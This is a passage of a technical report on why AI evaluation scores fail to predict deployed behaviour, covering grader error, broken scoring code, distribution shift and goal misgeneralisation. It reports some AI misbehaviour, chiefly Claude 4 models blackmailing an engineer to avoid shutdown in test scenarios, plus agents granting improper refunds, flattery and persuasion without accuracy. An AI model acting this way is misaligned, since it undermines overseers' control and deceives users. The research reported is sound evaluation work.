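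A clean test gives no way to estimate $\rho$, because all its results are identical. Qiu suggests estimating it from a pilot or from other systems' results on the same benchmark. Intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on tests concentrated in a few sources. Resampling whole templates from the test itself produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Resampling failed completely on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, when all 40 tasks came from one code repository, because there was no second repository to compare with.

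Correcting for related questions can also overturn comparisons between models. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, the questions come from a much smaller set of rules. Allowing for this cut the effective number of questions about fortyfold, to around 130, and widened the margin of error from ±1.2% to ±7.5%. The test could then no longer statistically separate three leading models. Even weak correlation matters when groups of questions are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. The typical correlation was only 0.001, but a few pairs of models differed mainly in particular subjects. After the correction, the test could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models, up from four.

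Sampling several answers to each prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot tell from the 4 in 328 how often users would receive one.

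To detect clustering, an investigator needs the result of every test case and a label for the template or document it came from. Failures concentrated in a few templates or documents suggest clustering. If the test covered a kind of request with only one template, a failure on that kind of request in use is weak evidence of a change after release, even if the system passed many variants of the template.

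### Choosing the most favourable result

An evaluator who makes many comparisons will find some differences that are only noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. On real data from six small models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three did afterwards.

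Selection is harder to correct when it happens in private. If developers test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, readers can't tell how much of that version's lead is luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release. If 27 equally good variants had independent sampling errors, the best would score about two standard errors above its true level on average. Related models tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the inflation. Under a range of assumptions, Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

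Leads on leaderboards are often too small to show that one model is better than another. Yang and Chen compared each model on one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard with the one ranked just below it, and 391 of the 394 leads had no statistical support, even before any correction for selection.

The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most had published scores above their median across different prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead.

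When developers release the version that scored highest on a test, any part of that score due to luck will not carry over to new cases. An investigator can run the released version on new cases from the same source as the original test. A lower score suggests that selection inflated the original score, or that developers tuned the system to the old cases. The development records should also show how many versions and prompts the developers tried.

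### A grader that makes mistakes

The grader's errors also distort a failure rate. Two numbers describe a grader. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader flags

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models that grade other models:

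$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.5% of outputs. The true failure rate is then $0.005/0.79$, or 0.63%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 63 are real failures, and the grader catches about 51 of them. It also flags about 99 acceptable outputs, so two thirds of its 150 flags are false alarms.

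The direction of the error depends on how common failures are. This grader overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 4.8% and understates it above that. A grader that never raises a false alarm always understates it. Specificity matters most when failures are rare. If this grader's specificity were 98.5%, the same 1.5% flag rate would imply no failures at all.

Evaluators rarely know how often a grader wrongly flags acceptable outputs or how often it catches real failures, so they have to estimate both rates from outputs that people have labelled. Suppose people label 500 acceptable outputs and 100 real failures, and the grader wrongly flags five of the acceptable outputs and catches 80 of the failures. If it then flags 150 of 10,000 test outputs, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the true failure rate runs from zero to 1.65%. Grading an unlimited number of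 further outputs would lower the top of the interval only to 1.59%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 labels on acceptable outputs. The labelled set can have a different proportion of failures from the test, but the grader has to make errors at the same rates on both.

Asking the same model for several verdicts on each output also helps less than it seems to. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect, a standard adjustment for correlated samples, to repeated verdicts. If the verdicts correlate at 0.5, five of them give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

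A model grader can mislead even when it agrees closely with people, which is the evidence developers often use to defend it. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw grader scores produced too many false positives, and that with many common measures of agreement the risk peaked when agreement was "almost perfect". A grader may agree with people on most outputs and still slightly favour, say, longer answers. If one model writes longer answers than another, this preference creates a false difference between them, and adding more cases makes the difference look more certain. Arawjo recommends estimating the grader's bias from a small set of human labels and correcting for it in the statistical test. Many papers also do not measure agreement properly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that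 corrected for chance.

An investigator can check a grader's mistakes by having people relabel a random sample of the outputs it flagged and another of the outputs it passed. After a surprise in deployment, the sample of passed outputs matters more, because it can reveal failures the grader missed. If failures are rare, a random sample may contain none, so the investigator should also test the grader on examples of the failure that users reported.

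### Scoring programs that fail without warning

Many benchmarks for agents use a program to grade solutions. The program gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that ran deliberately chosen solutions through official scoring programs. In Agents' Last Exam, the programs for 27 of the 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the programs for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even after the auditors had removed one block of its changes. Most of the defects made the scoring too lenient.

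Other faults arise in the code that connects the agent, the task and the scoring program. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one in an evaluation based on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. The benchmark's scoring function worked out the correct state by carrying out the reference solution in the agent's database, and it did not undo the changes. Chen's own software then scored each run a second time and counted the reference solution's changes as the agent's. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, which changed which agent ranked first.

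A scoring fault can also make an agent look worse than it is. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated a 13-point gap between two agent programs on a public leaderboard's airline tasks. τ-bench scores a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose program often finished without triggering that ending. The leaderboard had scored only 51% of that program's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Scoring them all raised the program's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to leave the database unchanged, so part of the gain reflects a lenient scoring rule. On tasks that required a change, success rose from 28% to 33%.

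None of these errors caused a crash or an implausible score. Liu proposes checks that take little effort, such as publishing the share of runs that the program scored and recording which version of the scoring code produced each result. An investigator can also test the scoring program on runs whose correct verdict is known. For example, an agent that does nothing should fail any task that requires action, but Caban cites an audit in which such agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Chen tested a set of checks by planting seven kinds of defect in scoring software. The checks caught most of them, but none detected overly lenient number matching.

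### What logs add to scores

A log of an agent's steps can show whether a recorded failure was the agent's fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined the logs of 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found faults in half of the tasks. Nine had reference answers that broke the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could solve five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. The first clues were tasks that nearly all agents failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than less capable ones.

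Reading the logs can also reveal dangerous differences between agents that a company would miss if it compared only their scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade on these tasks.

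*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts each of 150 recorded failures into one of four groups: a real failure by the agent, a scoring error, a broken task, or too little evidence to tell. Because it samples only recorded failures, it cannot find runs that the benchmark wrongly passed. Sampling the passes as well would help explain why a good score preceded bad behaviour.

The logs also need checking. In the archive that Liu examined, the software had listed the scoring program's actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the log showed the complete correct solution.

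### Simulated users

τ-bench and similar benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, because recruiting people for every test would be slow and expensive. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then carried out 18 of the tasks with the same agent. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them. Chance may explain some of this, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers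 of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with a single simulated customer would miss.

A larger comparison suggests why the results differ. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably.

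The tasks in such a test may match those in deployment while the conversations differ. In that case, the simulator that plays the customer has introduced a shift between the test and deployment distributions. An investigator can swap in another simulator to see whether the score changes. Comparing the test's conversations with real ones can then show what was missing, such as users who give incomplete information or refuse to accept an answer. The investigator should also check whether failures in deployment are concentrated among people who write differently from the simulator.

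### Behaviour that nobody measured

A test can have sound statistics, independent cases and an accurate grader but still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its users care about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. The benchmark checks whether code passes its tests, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable and maintainable. Adding cases to the benchmark would make the pass rate more precise but still wouldn't measure readability.

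Some behaviours have no public test. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers may test for these privately, but a high score on public benchmarks doesn't show whether a system can do them. More ordinary behaviours can also go untested. OpenAI had no dedicated test for flattery when it released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

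Agreement between graders does not reveal this problem, since they can all apply the same incomplete instructions. The most direct evidence is in the test's documents, which will contain no case designed to bring out the behaviour and no scoring rule that would have counted it as a failure. If the evaluators kept the outputs, an investigator can grade them again for the behaviour that caused trouble. If it appears at a similar rate there, the system already behaved this way during the test and nobody counted it. If a large set of saved outputs contains no instance of it, the cause is probably a difference between the test and use.

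## How does a change in tasks make a system fail?

A shift between the training and deployment distributions comes in three kinds, and each leads to failure in a different way.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose Burden's maze program is given a picture of a maze, $x$, and has to choose the correct route, $y$. Its training distribution combines how often each picture occurs, $p(x)$, with which route is correct for a given picture, $p(y \mid x)$.

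In the mildest kind of shift, the program gets more of the hard cases that were already in its training set, so only the input distribution $p(x)$ changes. Training lowers a program's average error, and rare cases have little effect on an average. If mazes with spiral walls make up 1% of the training set, the program can fail every one of them and still solve 99% of the set. If 30% of the mazes after deployment have spiral walls, that program will fail at least 30% of the time.

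The relation between input and correct answer, $p(y \mid x)$, can also change. For example, red doors may always have been unlocked in training, but a new builder locks them. The pictures look the same, and the better the program learned the old rule, the more reliably it is now wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, which would mislead a program that judges the tone of a text.

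Finally, some inputs in deployment may be absent from training, such as mazes with ladders between two floors. For these, $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$ but $p_{\text{deploy}}(x) > 0$. Training scores the program only on the training pictures, so it does not directly determine what the program will do at a ladder. Whether the program succeeds there depends on how it generalizes from what it learned.

Researchers often group the first and last kinds together. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, both define "covariate shift" as a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answers alone, which covers the spirals and the ladders. An investigator should keep them apart, because a breakdown of the old test results by type of maze could reveal the weakness with spirals but not the one with ladders. (Statistical methods can estimate how much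 each kind of shift contributed to a drop in performance.)

Training can even favour a feature that is useless after deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images and would also predict it in any held-out images from the same source. In the clinic, the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so doctors have not yet marked the lesions when they use it. A model that ignored the ink would therefore have worked better in the clinic, despite a lower score on the held-out test.

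### Equal scores, different behaviour

Every model that learns those skin images well will learn the same faulty pattern. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with underspecification, in which one training procedure could produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere, and which one the developers get is a matter of chance. Developers can detect underspecification by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

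D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score gave little indication of how well it would handle distorted pictures. Still, the seed explains only a small part of the loss, since average accuracy fell by 56 points and the copies differed from one another by only a few.

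Another of their experiments was closer to a real deployment. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 standard test images. Results on small samples vary more anyway, but a statistical test suggested that sample size alone did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). A set of skin-condition models also seemed to differ systematically on one skin type, but sampling error could account for the variation on the other three they tested.

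Later work on language models is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that training went very similarly across random seeds, apart from some outliers. Fine-tuning, the later, narrower training that adapts a model to particular uses, may depend more on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with different seeds varied both in their scores and in their answers to individual questions. In its opening example, two models with 60% accuracy make the same prediction in only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

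Agents with equal scores can still differ in ways that matter to users. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial-maintenance agent whose overall score hardly changed when its developers turned on extended reasoning, although its clarity score rose by 31 points. The paper also reports on a competition in which teams saw their results on a public test before a hidden one. The public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well for planning (a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams). For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The teams had built different agents and could tune them to the public test, so the changes in rank may reflect favourable selection as well as underspecification.

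### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system given unfamiliar tasks may stop functioning sensibly, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and got past the obstacles to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right.

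Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. More variation was necessary in a maze game, where a mouse had always found its cheese in the upper right corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when all the objects are familiar. In another of the games, an agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

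Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any system that learns. Their definition requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave in a way that fits a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the system need not represent it explicitly. One of their examples shows how this differs from a loss of capability. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the new partner and was penalised repeatedly.

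Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving an answer.

An agent can also cause the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game with apples, shields and monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer of the apples that earned its reward. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period without monsters and behaved properly in it.

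It is less clear how often this happens outside experiments. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it, and they leave the question open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two substantially different goals are equally good in training, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new settings, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

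A faulty reward can also give a system the wrong goal, even when its tasks don't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. It can be hard to tell whether a faulty reward or a change in tasks caused a failure. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues speculated that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers, and Shah and colleagues considered the case unresolved.

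From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for a playful style, which applied only in training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing in one context and the effect spread to others, so the explanation does not depend on unfamiliar requests.

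### A gap in Claude's safety training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown in fictional test scenarios where they acted as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent investigation of a training gap, considers three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged this behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other parts of training, or safety training had left a gap. It attributes the behaviour mostly to a gap, because the great majority of safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools.

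To test this, they added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to chat-based training exercises. The tools didn't help with the requests, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios. Further safety training also reduced misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that safety training had encouraged it. But those runs used only exercises aimed at preventing harm, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of training.

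Unfamiliar scenarios do not fully explain some other results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test scenarios, with good behaviour in every one, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values. A very different dataset, in which the assistant advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, achieved with 3 million tokens what the similar scenarios achieved with 85 million. The quality of the example responses evidently mattered too, since training on similar scenarios should have worked best if unfamiliarity had been the whole problem.

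Training on closely related scenarios also had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data.

### When is an input unfamiliar to a language model?

In Claude's case too, an input may be familiar from one stage of training but not from another, so "outside the training distribution" has no single meaning. The distribution also covers more than the text of a request. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts prompt formats, forms of interaction and users' goals as part of it, and adds that in interactive use the data depends on the model's own behaviour.

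Almost anything might be in the data from the first, broad stage of training, so it is hard to tell whether a task is new to a system. Researchers used to test image models on blurred or noisy pictures because curated training sets did not contain them. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and easily found similar distortions there. So they invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on them.

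Li and colleagues cite models' lower scores on the new distortions as part of their evidence that these distortions are less familiar. That is reasonable for choosing a harder benchmark, but it is circular to then explain the low scores by unfamiliarity. They also used a separate model to compare the pictures' visual features, and the new distortions were further from LAION than the old ones. An investigator needs independent evidence of this sort before attributing low scores to unfamiliarity.

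A problem that looks new may have been in the training data in different words, and a search for copies can miss it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded versions of benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data is public. They searched only 1% of the data from the broad stage of training, but found at least one reworded version of every problem in MBPP and of 76% of those in CodeForces, two sets of programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these versions.

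Lin and colleagues propose judging familiarity by whether training taught a model enough about a thing, rather than whether the thing ever appeared in training. By this standard, a common object can be unfamiliar if it has an odd shape or sits in an unrelated scene. This fits how models learn, but it moves the definition closer to "whatever is difficult for the model", which again makes it less useful for explaining failure.

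Researchers who need to be certain that an input is unfamiliar to a model can build the training set themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typing errors, so adding typing errors to an input makes it unfamiliar to the model.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect record of which inputs were unfamiliar would not explain a failure. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show that a model can get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. In one of their examples, brightening the pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% of them right.

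They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every input from outside the training distribution and accepts all others. In most of the 54 combinations of model and dataset they tried, it let through more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model had made them on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that many real detectors check whether an input produces atypical values inside the model or an unconfident prediction, neither of which establishes that the input came from a different distribution.

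The share of failures that occur on familiar inputs depends heavily on how common those inputs are in use. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar and the system fails on half of them, while it fails on 3% of the rest, about three quarters of all failures occur on familiar inputs. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) found that the leading image classifiers of the time still failed more than 1% of the time on data from their own training distribution. Performance declined gradually outside that distribution, so any sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is somewhat arbitrary.

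### Evidence that unfamiliarity caused the failure

An investigator therefore needs to know how often the system would have failed if the inputs had been familiar but otherwise the same. Let $f_u$ be the failure rate on the unfamiliar inputs and $f_m$ the rate on familiar inputs of equal difficulty. The share of failures on unfamiliar inputs that one can put down to unfamiliarity is then roughly

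$$\frac{f_u - f_m}{f_u}$$

If a system fails on 50% of unusual inputs and 3% of ordinary ones, 94% of its failures on unusual inputs are due to the inputs being unusual. If the rates are 4% and 3%, that share is only 25%, and most of the failures on unusual inputs would probably have happened anyway.

The hard part is finding inputs of equal difficulty. One way is to change only the suspected feature and keep the task the same. Patel and colleagues suggest rewording requests or renaming equipment, for example from "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06". If the agent handles the first name and fails with the second, the name triggered the failure. The second name may still be harder to process for reasons unrelated to training. A comparison model trained on such names can help check this. If it handles both names equally well, the second is probably not harder in itself.

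Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. Developers can add examples of the unfamiliar kind, retrain the system and see whether the failure goes away, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coins. For comparison, they should also retrain it with the same number of extra familiar examples instead, since more training of any kind might have helped. Developers can also remove examples. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports on versions of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, trained on web data without artistic renditions such as drawings. It found that a significant part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to renditions depended on having renditions in its training data.

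If the system seems to have pursued the wrong goal, the investigator also has to check whether it kept its skills. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well the agent performs on levels where the right and wrong goals call for the same behaviour, and how well it achieves the suspected wrong goal on levels where the goals conflict. High scores on both measures suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, while low scores on both suggest that it has lost capability.

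Most users of a commercial model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. They can still find out which feature of a task triggers the failure by changing one feature at a time, but usually only the developer can establish that the model failed because that feature was absent from its training.

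## How can a drop in performance be divided among its causes?

A drop in performance often has several causes, and fixing a minor one will recover little of the loss. An investigator who can measure performance both on a test and in use can sometimes estimate how many percentage points of the drop each cause accounts for. The methods for doing this compare the two measurements with estimates of results that nobody observed, such as how the system would have done if only the mix of tasks had changed. They differ mainly in how they make these estimates.

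### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the photo site Flickr, as the original researchers had done, kept to a similar upload period, and had crowd workers select those that showed the right object. Published models should have scored about the same on the old and new test sets if the pictures had come from the same distribution, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

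Let $S$ be the old test set and $D$ the distribution behind it, let $S'$ and $D'$ be their new counterparts, and let $L$ be a model's error rate. Researchers can observe $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$, but not the error rates on the full distributions. Adding and subtracting those two unknown rates splits the increase in error into three parts:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'})$$

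The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test set overstates a model's performance because researchers tuned models to it. This gap could be much larger than chance alone would make it, because researchers had spent almost ten years choosing designs and settings that did well on ImageNet's test pictures. The second bracket is the distribution gap, which comes from any systematic difference between the old and new pictures. The third is ordinary sampling error on the new test set.

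Sampling error was easy to rule out as the main cause. With 10,000 new pictures, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two.

One model's results cannot separate the other two parts, so Recht and colleagues tested models from a decade of research. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test pictures. If that tuning had inflated their scores, each point of accuracy gained on the old test should have come with less than a point on the new one. Each point actually came with about 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the early model AlexNet lost 12.5 points on the new pictures, while the best model lost 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the test set was an unlikely explanation and that the distribution gap accounted for most of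 the drop.

They acknowledge a gap in this argument. The comparison would look the same if tuning had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. Ruling that out would require a second random sample from the original pool of pictures, one that had been kept hidden from researchers for years, and they knew of none.

The slope is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Old and new accuracy are then related by

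$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}}) + v$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the new pictures are harder but equally varied, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is negative. A value of $v$ that takes the best model from 82.9% to 72.2% would take AlexNet from 56.5% to about 42%, a loss of 14 points. Harder pictures alone would therefore produce a slope above 1 between these two models, so a slope of exactly 1 would leave room for some overfitting in the later one.

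Recht and colleagues found that selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who pick a picture as an example of its class, was a strong clue to why the new pictures were harder. They assembled three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 73%, fell by 3.2 points at 85%, and rose by 2.1 points at 93%. A seemingly minor change in how pictures were chosen thus shifted accuracy by about 14 points. The main results come from the first set because it was meant to match the original pictures, whose average selection frequency was 71%.

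### How noisy selection created part of the drop

The match was worse than it looked, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the small number of workers, often about ten, who had judged each picture. With so few judgments, a picture's measured selection frequency can differ a good deal from its true one, and these errors do not cancel out when researchers use the measurements to choose pictures.

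They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time if they are flipped again. The Flickr candidates resemble the second pile because they were unfiltered, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for quality. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have reached it by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same measurement.

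In a simplified version of the selection process, with $n$ workers per picture, the chosen pictures follow a mixture of the distribution that the researchers wanted and the unfiltered one:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how true selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If both are 2, the unfiltered distribution makes up 29% of the mixture with 10 workers and 9% with 40, and its share stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

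Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers about each picture. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new pictures had been slightly ahead in the earlier measurements. Both averages were higher this time, probably because workers were screened more strictly. The screening should not have favoured either set, because the workers could not tell which set a picture came from. Engstrom and colleagues also found similar evidence in the earlier data. When they repeated the selection with five workers per picture rather than ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

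To find how much of the drop this explained, they estimated what accuracy would have been if the new pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the new pictures by their fresh measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgments still contain some noise, so they corrected for it in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how a result changes when one worker is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

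The correction also weakened the case against overfitting. The slope between old and new accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it no longer clearly exceeds 1. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, a real difference between the pictures, or further flaws in the selection. For example, the correction does not account for some workers selecting more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show. The original pictures had also passed two rounds of human selection, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only the second.

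The models did get more of the new pictures wrong, and those pictures were harder. But the evidence that the two sets were equally hard contained a measurement error. This error made an effect of how the pictures were selected look like an inability to handle ordinary new pictures. An apparent distribution shift between an old test and a new one can therefore come partly from a mistake in building the new one.

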